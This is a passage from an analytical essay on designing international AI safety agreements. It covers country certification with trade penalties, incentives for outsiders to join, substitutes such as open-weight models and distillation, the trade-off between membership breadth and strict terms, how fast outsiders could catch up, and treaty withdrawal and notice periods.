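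### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues want to combine the FATF's methods with trade penalties. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a government would have to license large data centres, large training runs and the companies that carry them out. They suggest possible thresholds of 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre and 10^24 calculations for a training run.

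National regulators would deal with the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. This should reassure countries with frontier developers, which don't want foreign inspectors seeing their companies' secrets. A country too poor to run its own AI regulator could ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. After a transition period, members that had not written these bans into law could lose their own certificates, which is meant to stop them from leaving enforcement to others. A government that wanted to exempt an outsider would have to get the international rule changed or risk losing its certificate.

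Civil aviation already works partly this way. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the American regulator decides that a country falls below the agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A country with a large market can exert a lot of pressure by itself, so the number of members matters less than which markets they control.

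Countries could turn away an aeroplane much more easily than a product designed with uncertified AI. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use it to write software or design a machine part, and a customs officer couldn't tell from the result. The ozone treaty's parties had the same problem with electronics that factories had cleaned with banned chemicals but that contained none of them. In 1993 they decided that banning such products was not feasible. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. An import ban would probably work for AI services sold openly by known companies but fail for most products made with AI's help.

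They also recognise that if a key market left the club, other members might stop enforcing the bans, and the arrangement could fall back to a weaker version or collapse. For AI, the departure of the United States alone could cause this. Their plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could continue a dangerous project by moving it to the defence ministry.

Treaties linked to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims, according to research cited by Trager and colleagues. But governments may be more willing to accept trade penalties in treaties they already intend to keep, which could partly explain the finding.

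### Paying outsiders to join

Benefits can close the same gap as penalties. In the example without penalties, suppose the four founders pay each of the other 16 states just over 2.5 to join, which costs each founder about 10. With all 20 states holding back, each gains 16.5 before payments, so a founder still gains about 6.5 after paying, compared with 0.5 in the club of four.

These payments give each founder more reason to leave, because a founder that leaves can stop paying as well as stop holding back. Nordhaus left payments out of his model for a related reason, which is that countries may never settle on how to divide a gain. Suppose three countries can share a gain of 300 and any two can decide how to divide it. They might start with 100 each, but two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, and so on without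 end. A treaty can reduce this haggling by fixing the benefits in its text, although the payers can still leave.

The main benefits on offer in AI are chips, access to models, and help with skills and safety testing. A government that has received chips keeps them if it leaves, as O'Keefe warned about his own scheme. A model's owner can cut off access over the internet at any time, so a member that leaves can lose that benefit immediately. A club could also keep the chips in data centres in member countries and give other members time on them.

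But governments would be unwise to rely on a benefit that the club can withdraw. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers in allied countries lost access without having broken any agreement. A treaty could promise access to every member that kept the rules and let an independent panel decide who had broken them. Without such a promise, many governments would prefer less capable AI that they controlled themselves. The Group of 77 has asked for the capacity to develop AI as well as to use it, but that is the benefit a safety agreement has the most reason to restrict.

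Trager and colleagues want their organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and spread the benefits widely. A country with no frontier developers could gain from joining, since the limits would restrict almost nothing it does today. These countries are the easiest to recruit and, for now, the least dangerous to leave out. Nordhaus found a similar pattern. Canada joined in 88% of the versions of his club that had a tariff, but South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, joined in only 45%.

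### What outsiders can get elsewhere

A penalty has less effect if the outsider can replace what it loses. In the 20-state example, suppose a rival supplier makes up for 40% of each member's penalty. The effective penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and joining becomes worthwhile only once 17 states are in, instead of 11. If the supplier makes up for half, joining is never worthwhile, because even 19 members could take only about 2.4 from the last outsider, which saves 2.5 by staying out.

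Chinese chips are still too scarce to be a good substitute. According to figures Anthropic cited, Huawei's chips provide only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's do, and Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. China could equip a few favoured partners, but it seems unlikely to supply dozens of countries with enough chips for frontier training in the next year or two. Smuggling and rented data centres are more immediate ways around chip restrictions, and neither requires China to make a better chip.

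**Downloadable models** are a much better substitute, because copying one costs almost nothing. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their models, and a country that loses access to American services can run these on modest hardware. In the joint British and American hacking tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got only about 60% as far as the best American models. How much that gap matters depends on the use: an army or a cyber defence agency would care about it, while a hospital that wants help with paperwork might hardly notice.

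**Distillation** also weakens exclusion. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It needs only an account, or a customer willing to pass the answers on, and not the stronger model's weights. In May 2026, Anthropic listed this as one of the ways Chinese companies keep up with American ones. Every country that gets model access as a reward for joining adds more accounts through which outsiders could do the same. Companies can limit how much each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns, but they first have to know who their customers are, which Anthropic could not quickly establish in June.

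A developer that distills another company's model by training on its answers still needs chips to train and run the new model, and will usually lag behind that company. Denying chips is therefore the most effective penalty today, and it works best against countries that want to train large models. Denying access to models is a weaker penalty, and will probably get weaker as free alternatives improve.

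China is a special case because it already faces much of the penalty, in the form of American chip restrictions, whatever safety rules it adopts. For those restrictions to work as an incentive, the United States would have to say what China could do to get them lifted and then keep its word. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and MIRI's draft treaty both propose such an offer, but the American government has not made one.

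### The risk of a rival bloc

Outsiders can also organise to retaliate. If every state outside the club in the 20-state example imposes a penalty of 0.25 on each member, a state that joins escapes the members' penalties but faces penalties from the remaining outsiders. Joining then benefits a state only once 15 states are in the club. A club of 12 whose members expected it to grow to 20 would shrink instead.

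The climate models are little help in judging this risk because each allows for only one club. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, outsiders retaliate with tariffs, but they don't offer each other chips, AI models or a rival set of rules.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is something like a second club. It promises its members help with AI and, as far as its terms are known, puts no limits on what they build. China proposed it several months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so it can't simply be a response to that group, although American chip controls are older than both. So far it is a weak rival, because it has not announced penalties for outsiders and China has few chips to spare for members.

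If a safety club cut off countries such as Brazil or Indonesia from its chips for refusing to join, their governments would have a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese manufacturers would have more customers to pay for new factories. The penalty would weaken each year, and the club would have helped create a group of countries outside its rules with their own supply of hardware. Penalties are therefore most useful early on, while there are few substitutes, and may no longer work if the club threatens them for years without using them.

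Making China a founder would address the problem of a rival supplier. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, adding China as a founder alongside the EU and the United States raises the carbon price that every country will accept from $53 to $89, because countries that stay out lose three large markets instead of two. The gain could be larger for AI. If China applied the same export rules as the United States and its allies, countries outside the agreement would have no other large supplier of advanced chips, and new Chinese models could come under the same limits on publishing weights. Models that people have already downloaded would remain in use.

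## Whether more members mean weaker commitments

If China helped found a safety club, it would also help write the rules, and it might insist on weaker ones than America's allies would agree to among themselves. Any additional founder brings the same risk. When decisions require consensus, the terms can be no stricter than the most reluctant government will accept.

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described how the countries around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing every meaningful limit on dumping. The countries also left out any way to enforce the minimal targets that remained, and pollution increased.

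### Who joins first

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that large agreements tend to end up deeper if they start with few members. In their model, members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them.

Suppose eleven states want caps on training runs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units of computing. If they all join at once and choose the founding cap by simple majority, they get a cap of 6, because the middle state's choice would win a vote against any alternative. If the five strictest states start alone, they get a cap of 3.

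The five founders then admit the other six. If a simple majority could change the cap, it would go back to 6. But if changes need three-quarters of the votes, nine of the eleven states must agree. Only eight want a looser cap, so it stays at 3. Had all eleven started together at 6, the five that wanted a tighter cap would also have been too few to change it. The same states with the same voting rules can therefore end up with a cap of 3 or 6, depending on which of them were there at the start.

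Countries that join later have to accept a rule they would not have chosen, so the founders may have to wait until those countries are more willing. Inspections might turn out to be less intrusive than the holdouts feared, or the disadvantages of staying out might grow. If neither happens, the club keeps its strict cap and its five members, and developers in other countries are not bound by the cap.

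The European Community is the usual example of this approach. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) recounts that it began with six states partly because others did not want to integrate as closely. Later applicants had to accept the existing law, and integration deepened as membership grew. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, similarly expect large groups to settle for shallower terms in their initial trade agreement, but not in the follow-up agreements.

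### When members can take on different duties

Gilligan mainly argues that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom get their result by assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If three states pollute a shared sea and only two are keen to clean it up, letting the third into an agreement gives those two no reason to pollute more, because the third gains nothing from their pollution. All three can gain if the keen states accept low limits and the reluctant one accepts a high limit that is still below its current emissions.

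In one of Gilligan's numerical examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four drafts the treaty, and every state it invites must accept.

| | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that drafts the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
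| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Adding the reluctant state makes three of the others cut more. They benefit from its reduction, so the drafter can ask more of them and still leave them willing to sign. (The drafter keeps a much easier target for itself, which is another reason for governments to want to be founders.)

Gilligan acknowledges that the reluctant state in this example would be better off if the other four went ahead without it. It joins only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would delay the treaty for everyone. In practice, the others could go ahead, and it could free-ride on them.

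This arrangement, like the easier second tier of a climate club, suits pollution better than AI training, where one country's looser limit could endanger everyone. States could safely pay different amounts towards safety research or inspections, but they would probably need the same limit on the most dangerous training. Gilligan accepts that some problems need a single policy. For example, countries that share a currency have to share a money supply.

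### A lower carbon tax for a wider club

*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) estimates how much members might give up when they do have to share one policy. In its model, a planner chooses a climate club's members, their shared carbon tax and their tariff on goods from outsiders to maximise world welfare. Countries can leave, alone or in groups, if they would do better outside.

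If no country could free-ride, the best tax would be $130 a tonne of carbon dioxide. If countries can leave, the best tax falls to $110, with a 50% tariff on outsiders. Several Middle Eastern countries and developing economies in South Asia and Africa would refuse the $130 tax whatever the tariff, because a tariff can't take away more than a country gains from trade. They join at $110. Russia and other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out. The big fossil-fuel producers among them would join only if the tax were very small, so it is better to keep the tax at $110 and leave them out.

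In an earlier draft of Bourany (2024), broad membership lowered the tax by a third, from $150 to $100, with only Russia outside. In the next version, the reduction was about 15%, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The trade-off also depends on which penalties the club can use. In Bourany's model, when the club can put tariffs specifically on oil and gas, which hurt the most reluctant countries most, every country joins with the tax set at the level that is best for the world. Similarly, a club that could deny a reluctant government the chips it needed would have less reason to offer that government weaker terms.

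Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet (2026) calculate in *Should We Stop the COPs?* that all 69 countries in their model could accept a uniform carbon price of up to $250 a tonne. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's highest price with every country taking part was $89. The models make different assumptions about what countries want and what happens if they refuse. But economists have studied carbon prices for decades, and if their estimates still differ this much, nobody can confidently say how strict an AI rule every government would accept.

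### What 211 environmental treaties show

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or a way to settle disputes. They then compared how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open.

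| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Help for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

Numerical targets discouraged countries from joining, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members, particularly if they offer help with the costs.

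This is encouraging for an AI treaty with inspections, but the evidence is limited. The data record each feature only as present or absent, so a target of a 1% cut counts the same as a target of 50%. Bernauer and colleagues admit that most of the enforcement provisions may be nominal, in which case governments had little to fear from them. They also studied only completed treaties, so the data don't show whether governments weakened a text to win members or gave up on a hard problem altogether. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries from joining.

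The very large figure for help to developing countries has a similar problem, since negotiators are most likely to offer help in treaties that need many developing countries to join. Counting ratifications also gives every country equal weight. The Kyoto Protocol received 109 ratifications, compared with the 64 the statistics predicted, but the United States did not ratify it.

A separate test suggests the opposite. Spilker and Koubi, who both worked on the 2013 study, looked at how 162 countries responded to 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They found that treaties they classed as "hard" deterred ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify if their constitutions required a supermajority in the legislature, as in the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate has to approve a treaty.

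Wide ratification is worth little if the treaty changes nothing. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) reviews research on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, writes on the Democracy Without Borders website that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not.

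In the fields where treaties had disappointed, enforcement was the only design choice the reviewers found that might improve results. Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers for that reason in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Together with the 2013 results, this suggests that AI negotiators who need to win over reluctant governments should offer money or more time before they give up enforcement. That conclusion is less certain because no one has shown that countries still join when enforcement is strong enough to hurt them.

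### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest AI example is the UN negotiations on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus.

At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference ended on 21 November, after an all-night session, with a much weaker decision, according to the *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be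 legally binding.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons will now run until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also cites American opposition. Either government can block the text too, because the drafters also have to work by consensus.

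Broad membership did weaken the mandate in one sense, because a large majority wanted a stronger one and could not have it while a few reluctant states took part. But the number of states was not really the obstacle. If Russia and the United States had met alone, they would hardly have produced a stricter text than the other 126 parties wanted.

The willing majority could negotiate somewhere else. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only partial restrictions. They had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict and have a hundred members but still not bind the armies whose weapons most worry its supporters.

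### Ways around the trade-off

Negotiators often start with a *framework convention*, a treaty with general aims and light duties that nearly every state can accept. They put the demanding rules into later *protocols*, which each state can join or refuse. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no targets for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added such targets two years later. The 1992 UN climate convention mainly asked governments to report on their emissions, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets for industrial countries. In data from Bernauer and colleagues, the climate convention had 170 ratifications by 2006 and Kyoto had 109.

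An AI framework convention could begin with incident reports and shared definitions, and a later protocol could cap training. This reverses the order that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advise, because it brings in the reluctant states before anyone has agreed on the strict rules. The weapons convention is also a framework with separate protocols. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it, but the consensus rule lets a state that has no intention of joining stop the others from writing one. Drafters of an AI framework could avoid this problem by letting any group of parties negotiate a protocol among themselves. They would still lose years, and governments might use the framework as an excuse to put off the strict rules.

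Giving states different duties can also keep reluctant ones in, as in Gilligan's example, but these agreements take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. If every state gets the same deal, some get more than was needed to persuade them to join. Tailored deals avoid this, but states have to negotiate each one separately. Twenty states that settled everything in pairs would need 190 agreements.

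Exemptions can also go out of date. Kyoto set no target for China, which became the world's largest emitter about a decade later. Exempting developing countries also drew political opposition from the start. In 1997, months before the protocol was finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound industrial countries without new commitments from developing ones. Instead of fixing a list of exempt countries, an AI treaty could apply its full rules to a country automatically as soon as a company there switched on a large data centre. But a government with ambitions in AI would foresee this and might refuse to join.

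A large treaty can also leave some decisions to a smaller group or a majority, so that one reluctant member cannot stop the rest. MIRI's draft, with its council of two, is the extreme version, and the Montreal Protocol is a milder one. If the protocol's parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them.

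Bernauer and colleagues found no sign that governments avoid treaties under which other members can outvote them. Treaties that required unanimity attracted no more ratifications than those that did not. But few of those votes can have threatened anything as valuable as a country's AI industry, and the United States or China would probably demand a veto over any change to a training cap. If both had a veto, the treaty could be no stricter than the more reluctant of the two would accept, however many other states joined.

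### Evidence that AI agreements could provide

Drafters of the Council of Europe's convention may have weakened its commitments to attract more members by setting looser terms for private companies. If the negotiating records show that they did this to keep the United States in, they made the concession for a country that has signed the treaty but still not ratified it.

The San Francisco Declaration could provide a second test if its ten signatories try to bring in more European countries. If its working groups agree on common export rules and then loosen them to admit those countries, the worry that more members mean weaker commitments will look justified. That worry will look weaker if the European countries accept the rules unchanged, or if the ten signatories never agree on any.

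Governments that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could also draft their own text before 2028. Comparing it with any text the 128 parties produce by consensus would show how much the reluctant states had weakened the written commitments.

A training cap is harder to judge, because no group of any size has agreed to one. A test would require a few states with frontier developers or essential chip suppliers to adopt a binding cap, and other states to then apply to join. Expansion would weaken the commitment if the founders had to raise the cap to admit the next five states, but not if the applicants accepted the original cap in return for chips or technical help.

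## How long small and large agreements last

A strict training cap among a few states would be worth little if it lasted only a year. It could fail because a member left, or because a developer outside the agreement caught up and the members' restraint no longer achieved anything. Adding members reduces the number of outside states that might catch up but increases the number of members that might leave. Both risks usually depend more on one or two states than on the total number.

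### How soon outsiders could catch up

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next-closest developer would need a couple of years to reach the point where the leaders stopped. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

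Newer estimates of the American lead are similar. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a lead of about seven months, and Anthropic estimated in May that it was several months or more. Anthropic wants the lead to be 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would make an American pause last two to four times as long as Scher and colleagues expect.

Outsiders can catch up more easily each year because better algorithms cut the computation needed for an equally capable model, about threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose today's best model took 100 units of computation and an outsider has one unit. An equally good model takes 33 units after one year and 11 after two, and the outsider can build one after about 4.2 years. If the outsider's computing power also doubles every year, the gap shrinks sixfold a year and it can build one after about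 2.6 years.

If the leader has R times as much compute as the outsider, and the outsider's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the outsider catches up after log(R) ÷ log(3g) years.

| Outsider's compute, compared with the leader's | Its compute stays the same | Its compute doubles yearly | Its compute doubles yearly, but training methods stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
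| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |

The last column shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. If methods stopped improving everywhere, an outsider with one hundredth of the leader's compute would need four more years. But a research ban among the members would not stop researchers in other countries.

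The results also depend heavily on the threefold rate. At tenfold a year, the same outsider would catch up in two years without buying any chips. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen faster than threefold a year, but that is a poor guide to training costs because companies also cut prices by running their models more efficiently and by training small models on the answers of large ones.

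China provides a rough check on the formula. By Epoch AI's October count, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so the formula puts China 1.8 years behind. Finke's figure is seven months, which the formula would give for a country with just over half of the leader's computing power. The difference is probably partly because no American company trains with all of the country's chips. Rival laboratories divide them up and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from the answers of American models. The formula may therefore overestimate the lag for any outsider that can copy the leaders.

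An American pause would stop the frontier from moving, so China's total computing power would matter more than its share of the world's. Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia, as Anthropic expects, and still supply enough chips for a Chinese company to reach the level where the Americans had stopped. But Chinese companies would have fewer new American methods and models to copy.

### What the example leaves out

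The worked example assumes that compute is the only obstacle to catching up. An outsider could take longer if it has enough chips but lacks engineers, data or the electricity to run them all together, or if members refuse to sell it more chips. It could also catch up much sooner by stealing the weights of the leader's best model, which would put it level on the day of the theft.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Members might get little warning of another such invention.

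Matching today's best models may not be dangerous. If the danger begins with models that need 100 times as much computation as today's best, an outsider with one hundredth of the leader's compute would start with 1/10,000 of what it needs. It would take 8.4 years to close that gap, or 5.1 if its compute doubled every year. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so drafters cannot count on that extra time.

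Better methods also make it easier for members to cheat. Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. If methods improved threefold each year, a single H100 could do the work of a 16-chip cluster after about two and a half years. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would then have to track individual chips and eventually ordinary computers, and adding members to the agreement would not slow this down.

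### Which new members buy time

An agreement lasts a year longer each time its best-equipped outsider becomes a third as strong. Recruiting China would therefore help a great deal, because China is the outsider that is only months behind. Adding fifty countries without large data centres would not delay the next-closest developer, though that developer would have fewer places to move.

If the United States and China both joined, all other countries would have at most 18% of the world's AI computing power, or a quarter of the American share. They could catch up in about 1.3 years if they pooled every chip, which they are very unlikely to do. To catch up alone in two years, a country would need a ninth of the American total, or nearly half of the computing power outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years therefore looks slightly too short. But they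 based it on how well different countries' models perform, and the Chinese case suggests developers can do better than their share of chips implies.

The members could delay catch-up for longer by bringing in the few other countries with large data centres and withholding chips from the rest. So a small agreement with the right members resists catch-up longest for its size. But it would have to keep adding members as more countries became able to train frontier models.

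### How often states leave

States seldom leave treaties, though they do so more often than people tend to assume. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. States ratified such agreements about 32,000 times in that period, or roughly 21 times for every withdrawal. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, had lost any member. Helfer infers that a few treaties turned out badly and lost several members each.

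Many of these exits matter little. A state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old version, and that counts as one withdrawal, just as leaving an arms treaty does. Threats to leave can be effective, but the figures don't include them. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to pressure the other members, and later rejoined both.

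*Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. They were most common during periods of global change, such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, since governments would probably treat it as a security agreement. But if AI changed the balance of power quickly, that would be the kind of period in which states have withdrawn most often.

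These counts do not compare small treaties with large ones. The clearest difference between them is legal. A treaty with many parties normally continues after one state leaves, while a treaty between two parties ends.

Two-party treaties can still last a long time. The American and Soviet treaty limiting missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 to 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after 15 years. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier.

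The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers. Any of them could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan did so, and the treaty ended after 14 years. That would be a very long time for an AI agreement, given how quickly outsiders might catch up. The naval treaty's parties could also watch each other build battleships, which takes years, whereas an AI laboratory that already had its chips could resume training almost at once.

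### Do larger organisations last longer?

The best evidence on size comes from international organisations, the permanent bodies that states create by treaty. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015. Organisations with more members were less likely to end, as were those open to every state. European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and African and American organisations about six times as likely.

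Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or within about ten years of its end. The 31 survivors had, on average, twice as many members as the 16 that ended. Organisations with restricted membership were three times as likely to end as those open to all.

A large organisation may survive because it has more money and staff, or because its members are spread over several regions, so a crisis in one leaves the others unharmed. Geographic spread would protect an AI agreement less, because if an outsider were about to build superintelligence, members on every continent would have the same reason to reconsider the agreement.

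Size may also result from success, because states join organisations that work and leave those that don't. A more serious problem is that an organisation may be large because it requires little of its members. Many long-lived organisations do technical work, such as setting rules for international post or standard weights and measures. A country that joins the Universal Postal Union gets its letters delivered abroad and gives up little. Security organisations did worse than technical ones, especially when they had no successor. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI could last for decades by asking similarly little of its members, but its survival would not be evidence that 193 states could keep a cap on AI training for as long.

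According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, many regional powers that leave an organisation in the hope of reform or a better alternative later return even though little has changed, because they realise that an imperfect organisation can be better than none.

The United States withdrew from multilateral institutions 115 times between 1945 and 2020. The institutions seem to have coped better when other powerful members were willing to take over leadership, or when they had enough resources and legitimacy of their own. If the United States left an AI agreement, other members could take over the chairmanship and the budget, but they could not replace the American share of the world's AI computing power.

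### Four agreements that lost members

| Agreement | Who dropped out | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | North Korea, 2003 | 190 states, or 191 if North Korea is still a party |
| Kyoto Protocol | Canada, 2012 | 192 parties, but several took no new targets |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, 2025–26 | About 160 states |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | United States, 2017, before ratifying | 11 of the 12 original signatories |

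North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments do not accept that it left lawfully. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions since then have not made it give up its arsenal.

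No other state has followed North Korea out of the NPT. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with most to fear, have American protection, so they could stay in the treaty without nuclear weapons of their own. The treaty remained largely intact because the other members' participation did not depend on North Korea's. But it did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, even though 190 other states stayed in. Other countries have been able to tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea because stronger states can deter it. Those states might be unable to deter a country that left an AI agreement and built superintelligence first.

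The Kyoto Protocol kept nearly all its parties, but some stopped accepting emissions targets. The industrial countries' first targets expired in 2012, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new ones, which they could do without leaving. Canada left when its emissions were far above its target. Its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work without the world's two largest emitters, China and the United States. The United States had never ratified it, and China had no target.

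The amendment that set the Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then the countries with targets produced only around 15% of the world's emissions. The absence of two pivotal countries therefore mattered far more than the continued membership of 192 parties. An AI agreement could likewise keep all its parties while its limits no longer applied to the main developers.

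Russia was the pivotal state for the landmine treaty, though it had never been a member. The five countries that left all border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed. None of the five was essential to the treaty, and most members are far from Russia and had no reason to follow them.

Under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Ukraine therefore could not complete a withdrawal, and announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other five left while they were at peace. An AI agreement with such a rule might likewise lose members as soon as a war over Taiwan looked likely, because they would want to leave before the rule could stop them.

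Eleven countries revived the trans-Pacific trade pact after the United States withdrew. The original text could take effect only if countries with at least 85% of the signatories' combined GDP ratified it, and the United States accounted for about 60%, so its withdrawal made that impossible. The other eleven wrote a new agreement that needed only six ratifications and suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted. It took effect at the end of 2018, and Britain has since joined.

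Chatham House cites this as evidence that economic groups can continue, and even thrive, after losing a key member. The EU also survived the loss of Britain, which had 16% of its GDP. But the remaining members of a trade pact still gain from selling to each other, while a cap on AI training gives its members no such benefit. If the United States left and resumed training, the other members would still be limiting their own training but would be little safer.

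Chatham House also points out that those groups had existing negotiations or agreements to build on, and that no superpower deliberately disrupted them. If middle powers lost the United States as a partner in an AI agreement, they could keep the agreement's inspectors, testing methods and chip rules. But they would need some way to make the United States accept the cap again for it to remain worthwhile.

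### How hard it should be to leave

Drafters can make leaving easier or harder. Helfer describes a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen agreements, most of them between two states. They found that 60% had a clause allowing a party to leave. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. An earlier survey of treaties from 1967 to 1971 put the overall share at nearly 90%, so the figure depends on the sample. Where a clause requires notice, the period is most often 12 or 6 months.

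An exit clause can help an agreement attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons to expect this. A government is more willing to join if it knows it can leave when others leave or circumstances change. It also has less to fear from the other members if they must give long notice before leaving. However, the same clause gives the government a lawful way to leave later.

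Rules that delay withdrawal can shorten a country's absence from an agreement, as they did with the Paris climate agreement. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's rules kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden brought it back 107 days later, though Trump gave notice again in 2025. An absence that short makes almost no difference to the climate, but it could matter more under an AI agreement, because a company could complete a frontier training run in about that time.

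### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends a shorter notice period for AI than most treaties have. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute and cannot switch off each other's chips. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members could leave on four months' notice. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the cap by the time it finished.

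A four-month notice period is shorter than about 72% of those in the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison. A member could leave only because of extraordinary events, but in arms treaties with similar wording, the departing state decides for itself what counts as extraordinary.

The short notice period would protect members from an outsider, but it would do little to protect them from each other. Members would keep their chips throughout, so one that wanted to resume the race would not need to build any first. The United States could give notice, prepare for four months and begin training on the day it left. China would expect this and might well give notice the same week.

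Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft is much stricter. It also lets a state leave because of extraordinary events, but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the state would have to remove its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, while other members monitored the process. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

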